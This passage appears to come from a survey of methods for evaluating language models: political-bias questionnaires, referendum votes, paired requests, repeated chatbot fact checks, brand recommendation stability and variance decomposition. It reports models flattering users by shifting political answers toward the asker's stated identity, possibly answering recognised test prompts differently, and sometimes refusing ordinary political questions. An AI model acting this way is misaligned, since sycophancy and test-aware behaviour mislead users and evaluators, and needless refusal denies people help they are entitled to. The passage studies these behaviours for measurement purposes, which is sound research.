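Their remedy is to give the model one elected Swiss politician's answers to 60 policy questions as context and have it predict that politician's answer to another question. They repeat this for 192 politicians and define bias as the average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who actually said yes. If the model predicts 60% and the true share is 50%, the bias is +10 points. This method gave steadier results across paraphrases. The average size of the bias was 29 points for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 5 points for the 405B model. But the method measures how well a model predicts politicians' answers, which may reveal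 little about how the model answers a user who asks for its own view.

Debevc and colleagues kept the Political Compass and varied everything around it. They tested eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. For each model they sampled 300 configurations, which differed in language, instruction wording, answer format, option order and other features. They then split the variance of a coordinate $C$ over the configurations $s$:

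$$\text{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s[\text{Var}(C \mid s)] + \text{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$$

The first term is the random variation in the model's choice of options under a fixed configuration, and the second is the effect of the configuration.

Averaged over all configurations, most of the models leaned left and libertarian. Instruction wording, language, answer format and whether the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing all significantly affected the coordinates. Debevc and colleagues interpret the differences between languages as measurement drift, not as a sign that a model reasons from a different political culture in each language. Two published coordinates may therefore differ only because the researchers used different prompts.

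### Who seems to be asking

A questionnaire can also give a model cues about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the asker's stated identity. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass, 25 items from the Pew Research Center's political typology, and 1,540 items from Pew's surveys of Americans.

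For the survey items, they used the Wasserstein distance to compare the model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. This is the share of answers that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far they must move along the scale. Suppose Democrats split 60/30/10 over a question's three ordered options, Republicans 20/30/50 and the model 50/30/20. To match the Democrats, the model would have to move 10% of its answers across the whole scale, a distance of 0.1. To match the Republicans, it would have to move 30%, a distance of 0.3, so the model counts as closer to Democrats on this item.

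When told nothing about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 survey items that most divide the parties and added one sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In a follow-up on 30 items, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Stated identity of the asker | Items closer to Democrats, range over six models | Asker wants the Democratic answer, average |
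|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

An asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI got nearly the same answers as one who gave no identity. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the unidentified asker, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean comes from the models adapting to the preference for left-leaning answers that they attribute to the asker.

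The evidence that answers depend on the asker is very strong, but the explanation of the default lean is less certain. A model that treats the Democratic answer as more plausible might also predict that the asker wants it, so the 75% could result from the lean rather than cause it. The researchers also note that such reports may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers.

They also report that models moved eight times as far towards the Republican asker as towards the Democratic one. That ratio depends on the scale, because when three quarters of the items are already closer to Democrats, there is little room to move further left. On the log-odds scale, which allows for this, the midpoints of the ranges in the table give shifts of about 1.9 to the right and 1.1 to the left. As further evidence of accommodation, the researchers note that models with a stronger left lean moved further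 right (a correlation of 0.80). But the shift is calculated from the starting position, which tends to produce such a correlation by itself, and with only six models 0.80 falls just short of significance.

Other studies confirm that the shift isn't limited to these questionnaires. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that models' answers about the environment also moved towards the user's stated ideology. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) assigned 200,000 invented personas to seven open-weight models, which answered as these people rather than replying to them. Adding a right-wing authoritarian label to the persona moved every model in the intended direction on the Political Compass. A left-libertarian label had less uniform effects, and three of the four smallest models moved the wrong way on the economic axis.

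### Policy questions and real referenda

A questionnaire is useful mainly if it predicts what a model does elsewhere. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on individual policies several times a year. Barmettler gave 66 models the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and analysed the answers to 67 of the questions. He also gave nine models the official information on 48 referenda held between 2021 and 2026 and had them vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time in the main condition, so the comparison covers the other eight.

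On Smartvote, he compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Answers run from 0 for no to 100 for yes, and agreement with a party is

$$100\left(1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference}}{100^2}\right).$$

For the referenda, agreement is the share of votes on which the model followed the party's official recommendation. Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and correlated these ranks with each model's agreement. A negative correlation means more agreement with the left.

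The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda. The eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referenda. A model's position on Smartvote didn't significantly predict whether its referendum votes were closer to the left or the right (correlation −0.25, 95% interval roughly −0.8 to 0.55), though eight models are too few to settle this.

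Two problems make the move to the centre hard to interpret. First, the models may have reproduced referendum results from their training data, because all the votes were in the past and the prompts included the title and date. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of 48 cases, including 12 of the 13 closest. A model that repeats known results will agree most with the parties that usually win, which in Switzerland are probably the centrist ones. Second, the two tests differ in the information they provide as well as in how concrete they are. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, while the main referendum condition gave only a short summary. A fairer test would use referenda held after the models were trained.

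Barmettler also tested the models on the referenda in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Consistency across the four languages ranged from 50% for Mistral Large to 98% for GPT-5.4, although memorized referendum results could explain the high figure.

Two models voted no almost regardless of the subject. Grok 4.20 supported 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large supported 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where it was the conservative vote. A questionnaire with mostly progressive proposals would therefore have made Grok look conservative, and vice versa.

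### Existing and new policies

Such a model may be averse to change or may tend to answer "no". Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026) studied aversion to change in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas, each setting climate benefits against another goal, such as biodiversity or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each dilemma once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Each of six chatbots answered 4,800 prompts, giving 28,800 answers in total.

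The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% when it was new. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against both introducing the pause and repealing it.

The study puts the odds of a recommendation to proceed at 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two overall percentages give a ratio of only

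$$\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.34/0.66} = 4.5.$$

The higher figure probably comes from comparing answers within the same dilemma and chatbot, which usually gives a larger odds ratio than pooling all the answers. Only 6.2% of the variation came from differences between chatbots, so all six seem to share the tendency.

The wind turbine example doesn't fully separate aversion to change from a habit of saying no, because answering "no" to both questions produces the same result. The habit is a real possibility, since PsyPost reports an experiment on moral dilemmas in which models favoured inaction and also leaned towards "no" when the wording made "yes" the equivalent answer. Asking half the time whether to keep a policy and half the time whether to repeal it would distinguish the two.

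The effect was weaker or absent in ordinary advice, with no strong sign of it in advice about recipes and home heating. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) also reports that the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people in the same country already buy them. People also favour existing arrangements. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), participants rated a town layout lower when they read that it was planned than when they read that it already existed.

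In a political questionnaire, "Should the country introduce a minimum wage?" measures both the model's view of minimum wages and its view of change. A researcher can separate the two by also asking about a country that already has a minimum wage.

### Realistic writing requests

Many people ask chatbots for help with essays, but few ask them to rate 62 propositions, so Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench, a set of 2.49 million prompts that request texts on political issues. They took templates such as "Write an essay about X" from real chat logs and replaced X with an issue, phrased neutrally or with a slant. Researchers using IssueBench then classify the stance of the full text the model writes.

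Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a similar study from the Swedish election campaign. Six models produced about 148,000 texts from 77 writing tasks on 107 issues. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT mostly wrote balanced texts. Grok deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender.

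Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, points out that mechanically filling gaps in templates produces positions that hardly anyone holds, such as "climate change is good". He compared real prompts from chat logs with templated prompts and with fully synthetic ones, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from detailed instructions and real examples. The prompts covered three policy issues and three international conflicts, and asked for writing help, information or the model's opinion.

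Three people ranked 120 sets of three prompts (one real, one synthetic and one templated) by how likely a real person was to type them. Real and synthetic prompts had almost the same average rank (1.25 and 1.26), and templated ones were judged less likely (1.53). Three language models separated the templated prompts from the others even more sharply. If models can recognise a template as a test, they may answer it differently, although Chalkidis didn't check whether they do.

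He found that the two kinds of constructed prompt gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance. The difference was clearest when the user was supposed to be neutral. Templated prompts then overstated the model's lean in the direction suggested by the text inserted into the template. For example, the prompt "Write an essay about climate change being severe" already contains a position, so a model that follows the instruction appears to hold that position.

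This is a good reason to distrust estimates from templates with loaded wording, but it doesn't establish that estimates from synthetic prompts are correct. The comparison covered only two models, and one language model generated all the synthetic prompts, so any slant in the questions it generated as neutral would affect every result. Real prompts would be the natural standard, but the chat logs contained too few for many combinations of topic, task and stance.

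### Paired requests from opposite sides

Developers test their own models with paired requests from opposing political sides. The design resembles a counterfactual pair, except that the two requests ask for different things. Good replies will therefore differ, and the grader has to judge whether they are equally helpful.

In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One request might ask for an argument in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an argument in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the replies by three rules:

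- Even-handedness: both replies engage with the request, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: the reply acknowledges counterarguments or uncertainty.
- Refusals: the model declines to help.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not stated | not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
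| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not stated | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gave even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results. It wrote the test, trains Claude to behave in ways that score well on it, and used Claude as the main grader. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the results while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The company took some precautions by releasing the prompts and grading instructions, reporting that two competitors scored higher than its own models, and checking the grades with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political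 bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

The comparison between companies is weaker than the one between Claude models because Claude ran with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic itself says that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side gets the weaker replies. If 6% of pairs fail, the weaker reply may always go to conservatives or may go to each side equally often, and only the first would be systematic bias. Publishing the failures by side would show which is happening.

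OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics. The five range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking grades each reply on its own, from 0 for objective to 1 for very biased. It checks whether the reply dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's slant, states political opinions as the model's own, covers only one side, or refuses without good reason. In The Decoder's example, a user asks why the United States spends money on "endless wars" instead of healthcare. A reply that agreed scored 0.67, and one that set out several perspectives scored 0.

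OpenAI reports bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30% less bias for the GPT-5 models. Charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones. Törnberg and Schimmel found larger shifts for conservative askers, but the two findings are compatible because OpenAI measures the distance from a balanced reply, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured the distance from the model's usual answer.

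The company also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 200 were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 2% of the political ones. OpenAI has much the same interest in the results as Anthropic, since it defines objectivity by its own rules and grades its models with its own model. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the test and describes the company as a leader in such evaluations, but it gives no new scores.

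Both tests reward balance, and neither directly measures whether the replies are true. On a question where the evidence clearly favours one side, a model could score well by making the two sides look equally well supported.

### A stable lean, the instrument or the context

The evidence for a stable lean is that it recurs across models and tests. It appeared on three instruments in all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested, in 66 models on the Swiss questionnaire, and in most open-weight models after averaging over 300 configurations. Barmettler also cites research in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in political scores and phrasing less than 2%. One badly chosen prompt can't explain all these results, but nearly all of them come from multiple-choice questions that didn't identify the asker, so they mainly show that the lean is stable under those conditions.

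The political lean of the answers changes a great deal under other conditions. One sentence about the asker reversed the lean on most survey items, and the lean didn't carry over to the Swiss referenda or the Swedish writing tasks. The reversal probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, because few users announce their party before asking a question. In the audit of real accounts, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations moved answers towards the user's own party by only 0.10 standard deviations.

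The three explanations are therefore compatible. Models seem to have a default political tendency, often to the left, but its measured size depends on the test, and a user can override it. A model's score on a political scale is a poor guide to how it will summarise the news or help with a speech. Researchers who want to study those tasks should collect summaries or speeches, request them from both sides, and vary the wording, the language and the information the model has about the user.

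## Observing chatbots as the public uses them

A researcher who tests a model through a programming interface (API) decides what text the model receives, but someone who types a question into a chatbot's website controls only part of it. The provider adds instructions that users can't see, and its software may add web pages it has just found, details from earlier conversations, or the user's location. An evaluator using the website can still repeat a question and count the answers, but she can't hold the rest of the prompt fixed and usually doesn't know what it contained.

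A researcher who uses a chatbot's website can't keep the model version constant either. The provider picks the version and can replace it without notice, whereas many APIs let users request a dated version. Even a dated version can change a little. Żatuchin (2026) points out in *The Dice Roll Method* that providers can alter how they batch requests, compress the model or filter its replies without changing the version number.

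### Testing through the API or the website

In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking models about online claims just before publishing its own articles on them. Its reporters wrote neutral questions that a reader might ask and sent them through APIs to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, three of the models treated a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

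OpenAI objected that an API isn't the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The objections have some force, since two of the three Gemini models came from an older generation. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, presumably when the fact checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show what answers a reader would have got from the website on the first day.

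Full Fact also repeated its questions after publishing each article. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now answered correctly. On two other claims, Grok and one Gemini model corrected themselves and cited the fact checks. Those citations are much better evidence than the timing alone that the fact checks caused the corrections, because other websites may have debunked the claims in the same week. Grok also withdrew a false statement about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

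### The same questions every day

In October 2026 the charity Full Fact published the first results of a more regular test in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots (five, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*) the same questions every day for ten weeks, then scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, balance on civic questions, and consistency, which Full Fact defines as giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

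Full Fact reports clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. How rare these failures were depends on whether a "case" means a pair of model and question or a single answer. Five models and 22 questions make 110 pairs, and one answer a day from each pair for ten weeks would make 7,700 answers.

Full Fact compared the answers with its own and found other recurring errors. Chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

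A chatbot that answers a question wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may not have changed. If it gives the right answer with probability 0.7 every day, its answers on two consecutive days differ with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. Over ten weeks, it would switch between right and wrong about 29 times without any update. To distinguish a real change from chance, an evaluator has to ask the question several times a day. If all five answers are wrong on Sunday and all five are right on Monday, something has probably changed.

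Finding out what changed is harder, because the provider may have replaced the model or rewritten its hidden instructions, or the web search may have found a new page. The evaluator can narrow this down by sending the same questions to a dated version of the model through the API, with web search switched off. If those answers stay the same while the website's answers change, the cause is more likely to be in the product than in that version of the model. The evaluator should also use an account without memory, because the chatbot may otherwise draw on its answer from the day before.

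Changing questions also complicate comparisons over longer periods. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. The Decoder reports that Perplexity, a search chatbot, went from debunking every claim to repeating almost half within a year.

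A change as large as Perplexity's is hard to put down to chance. The smaller movements in the average are less certain, because the claims come from current news and some months' claims may be harder to recognise as false. The January round used only ten claims. For a single chatbot with a rate of 28%, the standard error could be as high as

$$\sqrt{0.28 \times 0.72/10} = 0.14,$$

or 14 percentage points. NewsGuard also includes leading questions and prompts that imitate people trying to spread falsehoods, so its percentages don't apply to ordinary use. To measure change in the chatbots alone, an evaluator would have to keep some of the same claims in every round, as Full Fact does with its questions. Old claims have their own drawback, since the web fills up with articles debunking them.

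### Lists of recommended brands

Companies now pay for reports on how high chatbots rank their products. Rand Fishkin of the marketing research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks brands in AI answers, tested whether such rankings are stable enough to measure. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes the test, in which 600 volunteers gave 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. The 2,961 answers covered products and services from headphones to cancer hospitals. The researchers turned each answer into an ordered list of brands and compared the lists.

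Two answers to the same prompt contained the same brands less than 1% of the time. Driftspear's *AI Recommendations Are Random — But Visibility Isn't* puts the chance of the same brands appearing in the same order at roughly 1 in 1,000. The share of answers that mentioned a given brand was much steadier over 60 to 100 runs, according to the summary *Study* (2026).

These findings are compatible, because an exact match is a very strict requirement. Suppose a chatbot chooses from ten brands and includes each one independently with probability 0.7. Two answers treat any one brand the same way with probability 0.58, and all ten the same way with probability

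$$0.58^{10} = 0.004.$$

The lists then match in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, even though every brand's true rate stays at 70%. A low match rate therefore doesn't show that the recommendations are arbitrary.

A single ranking is nearly useless to a company that wants to know where it stands. The appearance rate is more useful but imprecise. With 12 prompts and three assistants, the study has about 82 answers for each combination of prompt and assistant. A brand that appears in 70% of 82 answers has a 95% interval from 60% to 80%, which is enough to separate it from a brand at 40% but not from one at 65%.

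The study can't show how much of the variation came from chance, because the volunteers asked over two months and may have differed in location, account and stored memory. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* explains that Google's results also mix two products, since the researchers used AI Mode when no AI Overview appeared. The variety among volunteers is realistic, because customers differ in the same ways, but the 1% therefore reflects the experience of different people rather than the randomness of one model. Gumshoe.ai also has an interest in the conclusion that appearance rates are worth tracking.

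The researchers also examined prompts written in people's own words. These had very little in common (average semantic similarity 0.081), but the same core brands still appeared consistently in the answers. This is encouraging for anyone who tracks brands with a few standard prompts, at least in categories where a few names dominate.

Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* describes a more tightly controlled design, in which the company sent all its queries from one browser and one internet address in the San Francisco Bay Area. It asked about 33 product categories, using four wordings for each and running every query three times. Google's AI and ChatGPT agreed on 47% of identical queries. Interpreting that figure requires comparing it with how often each assistant agrees with itself when a query is repeated. Using one address removes differences in location but limits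 the results to shoppers in that region.

### How many runs are enough

Żatuchin's protocol is meant to make studies like these more statistically rigorous. It treats the total variation as the sum of parts due to random sampling, prompt wording, the choice of model, changes over time, and interactions between these. Repetition averages out only the variation due to random sampling.

To set the number of runs, Żatuchin uses a reliability coefficient, $G$. Suppose a researcher measures how many brands a chatbot names in answer to each of several questions. Let $\sigma_c^2$ be the between-item variance of that number and $\sigma_e^2$ the within-item variance. With $n$ runs per question,

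$$G = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}.$$

A value of 1 means that the measured differences between questions are all real, and 0 means that they are all noise. A common target is 0.8, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 4\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_c^2}.$$

The researcher estimates the two variances in a small pilot and then calculates how many runs she needs.

The answer depends heavily on what she compares. For 250 different questions about brands, $G$ was 0.96 with five runs, and one or two runs were enough to reach 0.8. For five versions of a single question about Valentine's gifts, $G$ with five runs was only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. If 0.27 is accurate, she needs 54 runs to reach 0.8. She would need 19 at the top of the interval, and no number would be enough at the bottom, so this pilot was too small to show how many runs she needs. Different questions are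 easy to tell apart because their answers differ so much, but the answers to versions of one question may hardly differ.

Five runs of each prompt can be plenty for mapping which questions produce long lists of brands, but far too few for testing whether gift suggestions for men and women differ. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs of each prompt detected even a large difference between two prompts less than a fifth of the time, and an 80% chance of detection took 15 to 25 runs.

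The protocol's history is a reason to run a pilot rather than rely on a rule of thumb. The first version offered fixed tiers, with reliabilities of 0.58, 0.74 and 0.81 for 5, 10 and 15 runs. Żatuchin withdrew them in the second version because the analysis program had replaced the real data with synthetic data. Another test had mistakenly counted how often the word "Research" appeared in each answer. These errors don't affect the variance formula, and its predictions held in 37 of 39 cases in a later check on three independent datasets. However, all five main datasets come from Żatuchin's research group, and his company, Rankfor.AI, uses the protocol in a commercial product.

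Żatuchin looks for changes over time by comparing results from separate periods with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible number of brands, the researcher calculates the share of answers in each period that named that many or fewer. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two periods' shares. If 40% of answers in March and 65% in April named five brands or fewer, and no other gap is larger, the statistic is 0.25. A significant result shows that the answers changed but not why. The test is more informative with a dated version of a model than on a public website, where the version may have changed.

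### Replaying real conversations under different names

A chatbot's provider can run experiments that outsiders can't, because it controls everything its product sends to the model. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, used this feature to test whether the name affects the replies. First-person fairness means fairness towards the person using the chatbot, whereas most name-swap tests measure fairness towards people the model judges, such as job applicants and patients. The researchers argue that first-person fairness matters because people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

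"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" took the first messages of real conversations and generated replies as if the user had a different name. It didn't replay whole conversations because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. A language model compared the replies and sorted requests into 66 common tasks, which make up about a third of all prompts. Using a model also limited how many private chats people had to read. The study covered six OpenAI models, two genders, four racial groups and millions of chats.

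One example is a request for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects in the replies differed between two user names, but became the same when the researchers changed "5" to "some". The effect of a name can therefore depend on a single word of the request.

To allow for chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes (such as engineering projects for the woman and education for the man) from the rate of stereotypes, as in the bias index. In a random sample of English prompts, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The breakdown by task is more informative, because many requests leave little room for a stereotype and so lower the overall rate. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, was above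 2%. All the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of replies, such as their accuracy or clarity. In the four models they compared with earlier versions, biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred replies.

The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. The language model's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with those of human raters, but the correlation was weaker for racial stereotypes. A name is also a weak cue for race, as the earlier comparison of cues showed. Because only the name changed, Eloundou and colleagues can attribute a systematic difference to it, which SparkToro and Full Fact can't do for the differences they observed. However, they can't measure bias in response to how people write or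 what they ask about.

OpenAI can't release the private chats, so outsiders can't reproduce the figures. The researchers did publish how OpenAI's models receive a user's custom instructions, so others can test names or whole profiles on their own prompts. Later studies have looked at more than names. *Consistency AI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, without their developers' involvement, to see whether people from different demographic groups who ask identical questions get inconsistent facts. The election audit of real ChatGPT accounts came closer to ordinary use by including what ChatGPT had stored about each person.

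## Statistical models that separate the sources of variation

A model's score depends on the items, the wording, the judge and chance. Most of the studies described so far varied only one or two of these. A researcher who combines items, wordings and judges systematically can estimate the effect of each from a single dataset. She then knows how uncertain her score is and which change to the study would reduce that uncertainty most.

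### Why more items aren't enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a model's replies to customers are acceptable. She writes 200 customer questions, gives them to the model in one wording, and has one LLM judge mark every reply as acceptable or not. The marks have a variance of 0.12 between questions. Another wording would typically move the overall score by 2 percentage points, a variance of $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. Another judge would typically move it by 3 points, a variance of 0.0009. Each of these variances is a variance component, the part of the total variation that comes from one source.

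Averaging over 200 items divides the item variance by 200. But the wording and the judge are the same for all 200 replies, so any shift they cause stays in the average.

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one wording, one judge | $\sqrt{0.12/200 + 0.0004 + 0.0009}$ | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 items, one wording, one judge | $\sqrt{0.12/2000 + 0.0004 + 0.0009}$ | 3.7 points |
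| 200 items, three wordings, three judges | $\sqrt{0.12/200 + 0.0004/3 + 0.0009/3}$ | 3.2 points |

The last two designs cost about the same, 2,000 ratings and 1,800, but the one with more wordings and judges is more precise.

The usual standard error formula, $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$, treats the items as the only source of error. It gives 2.4 points for 200 items and 0.8 points for 2,000, so the error it omits from wordings and judges makes up a larger share of the total as the sample grows. If the score is meant to hold for other reasonable wordings and judges, a 95% interval from this formula contains the true value in about 73% of studies with 200 items, but in only 32% of studies with 2,000.

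### Generalizability theory

Educational testing has the same problem, because an exam mark can depend on the questions, the examiner and the day. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out a solution, generalizability theory, in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard reference. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply the theory to ratings by language models.

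The researcher first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as good replies from bad ones. Anything else that could change a score, such as the wording or the judge, is a factor. She then decides whether each factor is random or fixed. A factor is random if its levels in the study stand in for others she could equally well have used, and fixed if she cares only about those levels. A team that will always use the same wording and the same judge can treat both factors as fixed, and the standard error of 0.8 points is correct. A researcher who wants to generalize about the model's replies can't treat both as fixed, even if she has the same data.

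Factors can also interact. Suppose judge A gives two replies scores of 5 and 3, and judge B gives them 4 and 2. B is stricter, but the two judges agree on which reply is better. Judge C gives the same replies 2 and 4, so C is as strict as B on average but prefers the other reply. This kind of disagreement about particular items is an item-by-judge interaction.

The researcher first runs a pilot that crosses some items with several wordings and judges, repeats each combination at least twice, and estimates the variance components. She then uses these components to project the precision of other designs before running them.

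Kishore demonstrates this with simulated ratings of 120 requests that learners of English made to a professor. Five runs of one model with one prompt agreed very well (median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93). The generalizability coefficient, the same measure as Żatuchin's $G$, was much lower when other prompts and models also counted as sources of error.

| Prompts | Models as judges | Runs | Ratings per text | Coefficient |
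|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models gave a higher coefficient than five repeats of one prompt. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation, so the table illustrates the method and isn't evidence about real models. The coefficient also depends on the claim being made. For the last design, it rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the three models are treated as a fixed factor, but the result then describes only the judgments of those three models.

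Technical problems can make a pilot's results misleading. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of repeated requests to a panel of judges at first returned exactly the same reply, because the service relaying the requests had stored the earlier replies and sent them again. If Anand hadn't noticed this, he or she would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

### The formula term by term

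Messing adapts generalizability theory to evaluations of language models. For $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ runs of each combination, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{ip}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_{pj}^2}{VM} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{NVM} + \frac{\sigma_\rho^2}{NVMR},$$

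leaving out two terms for interactions with temperature.

| Component | What causes it |
|---|---|
| $\sigma_i^2$ | Some items get higher scores than others |
| $\sigma_p^2$ | Some wordings raise or lower all scores |
| $\sigma_j^2$ | Some judges are more lenient than others |
| $\sigma_{ip}^2$ | A wording raises the scores of some items and lowers those of others |
| $\sigma_{ij}^2$ | Judges disagree about particular items |
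| $\sigma_{pj}^2$ | A wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient |
| $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ | Effects peculiar to one combination of item, wording and judge |
| $\sigma_\rho^2$ | Differences between runs of an identical prompt |

Each component is divided by the number of separate draws that the average contains. The number of runs appears only in the last term, which is usually small already because its denominator also includes three other numbers, so repeating runs helps little.

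Messing estimates the components by fitting a linear mixed model, called "mixed" because it has both fixed and random factors. Roughly, the software searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable.

Messing classifies judges as a fixed factor because researchers usually choose them deliberately. But he includes their differences in the formula so that the interval also allows for other judges the researcher might have chosen. The interval is therefore too wide for someone interested only in the judges actually used. In his simulations of that case, 95% intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

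### Judges dominate one benchmark and items another

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the non-profit that funded his work. Three judges decided whether 141 replies from four models were safe, using five wordings of the judging instruction.

| Source of variance | Share, five wordings and three judges | Approximate share, one wording and one judge |
|---|---|---|
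| Judges | 43.8% | 33% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% | 5% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% | 13% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% | 47% |
| Wording | under 0.5% | under 1% |

The three sources that involve judges together account for 73% of the variance, and they accounted for 68% to 83% when Messing left out one judge at a time.

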